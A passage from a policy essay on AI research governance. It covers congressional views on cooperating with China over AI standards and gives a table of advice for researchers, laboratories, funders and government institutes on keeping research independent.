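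International cooperation on AI need not conflict with American interests, and some members of Congress present it as American leadership. On 24 September 2026 the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, urged President Trump to lead work on international standards and to coordinate with China on testing and incident reporting. But Obernolte and Trahan's draft would exclude China from the coalitions it proposes for setting standards. Researchers who want support from both the caucus and the draft's supporters may have to defend exchanges with Chinese scientists to some of their allies.

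### Who should do what

No one actor can do all of this. The table suggests where each might start and which mistake would be easiest to make.

| Who | Where to start | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researcher | Publish methods and data; learn legal rights before a dispute; describe any ties accurately | Dropping a topic when a change of wording would be enough |
| Laboratory or evaluation group | Disclose donors; invite hostile reviewers; offer some tests that the government needs | Letting one donor or agency decide what to study |
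| Funder | Pay for replication, legal defence and topics the state neglects; encourage other donors | Paying investigators and campaigners without keeping them separate |
| Government institute | Seek a basis in law and support in both parties; explain its work as security where that is true | Claiming that nothing has changed after dropping a topic |

Funders can do most to ease the conflict between being useful to a government and keeping a broad research agenda. When a government institute gives up research on bias to concentrate on weapons and cyber-attacks, a foundation can pay for that research elsewhere. A laboratory can take a government contract for one kind of test and use other money to study questions the agency would rather avoid. It should settle its right to publish before signing, because it will have less bargaining power once its staff depend on the contract.
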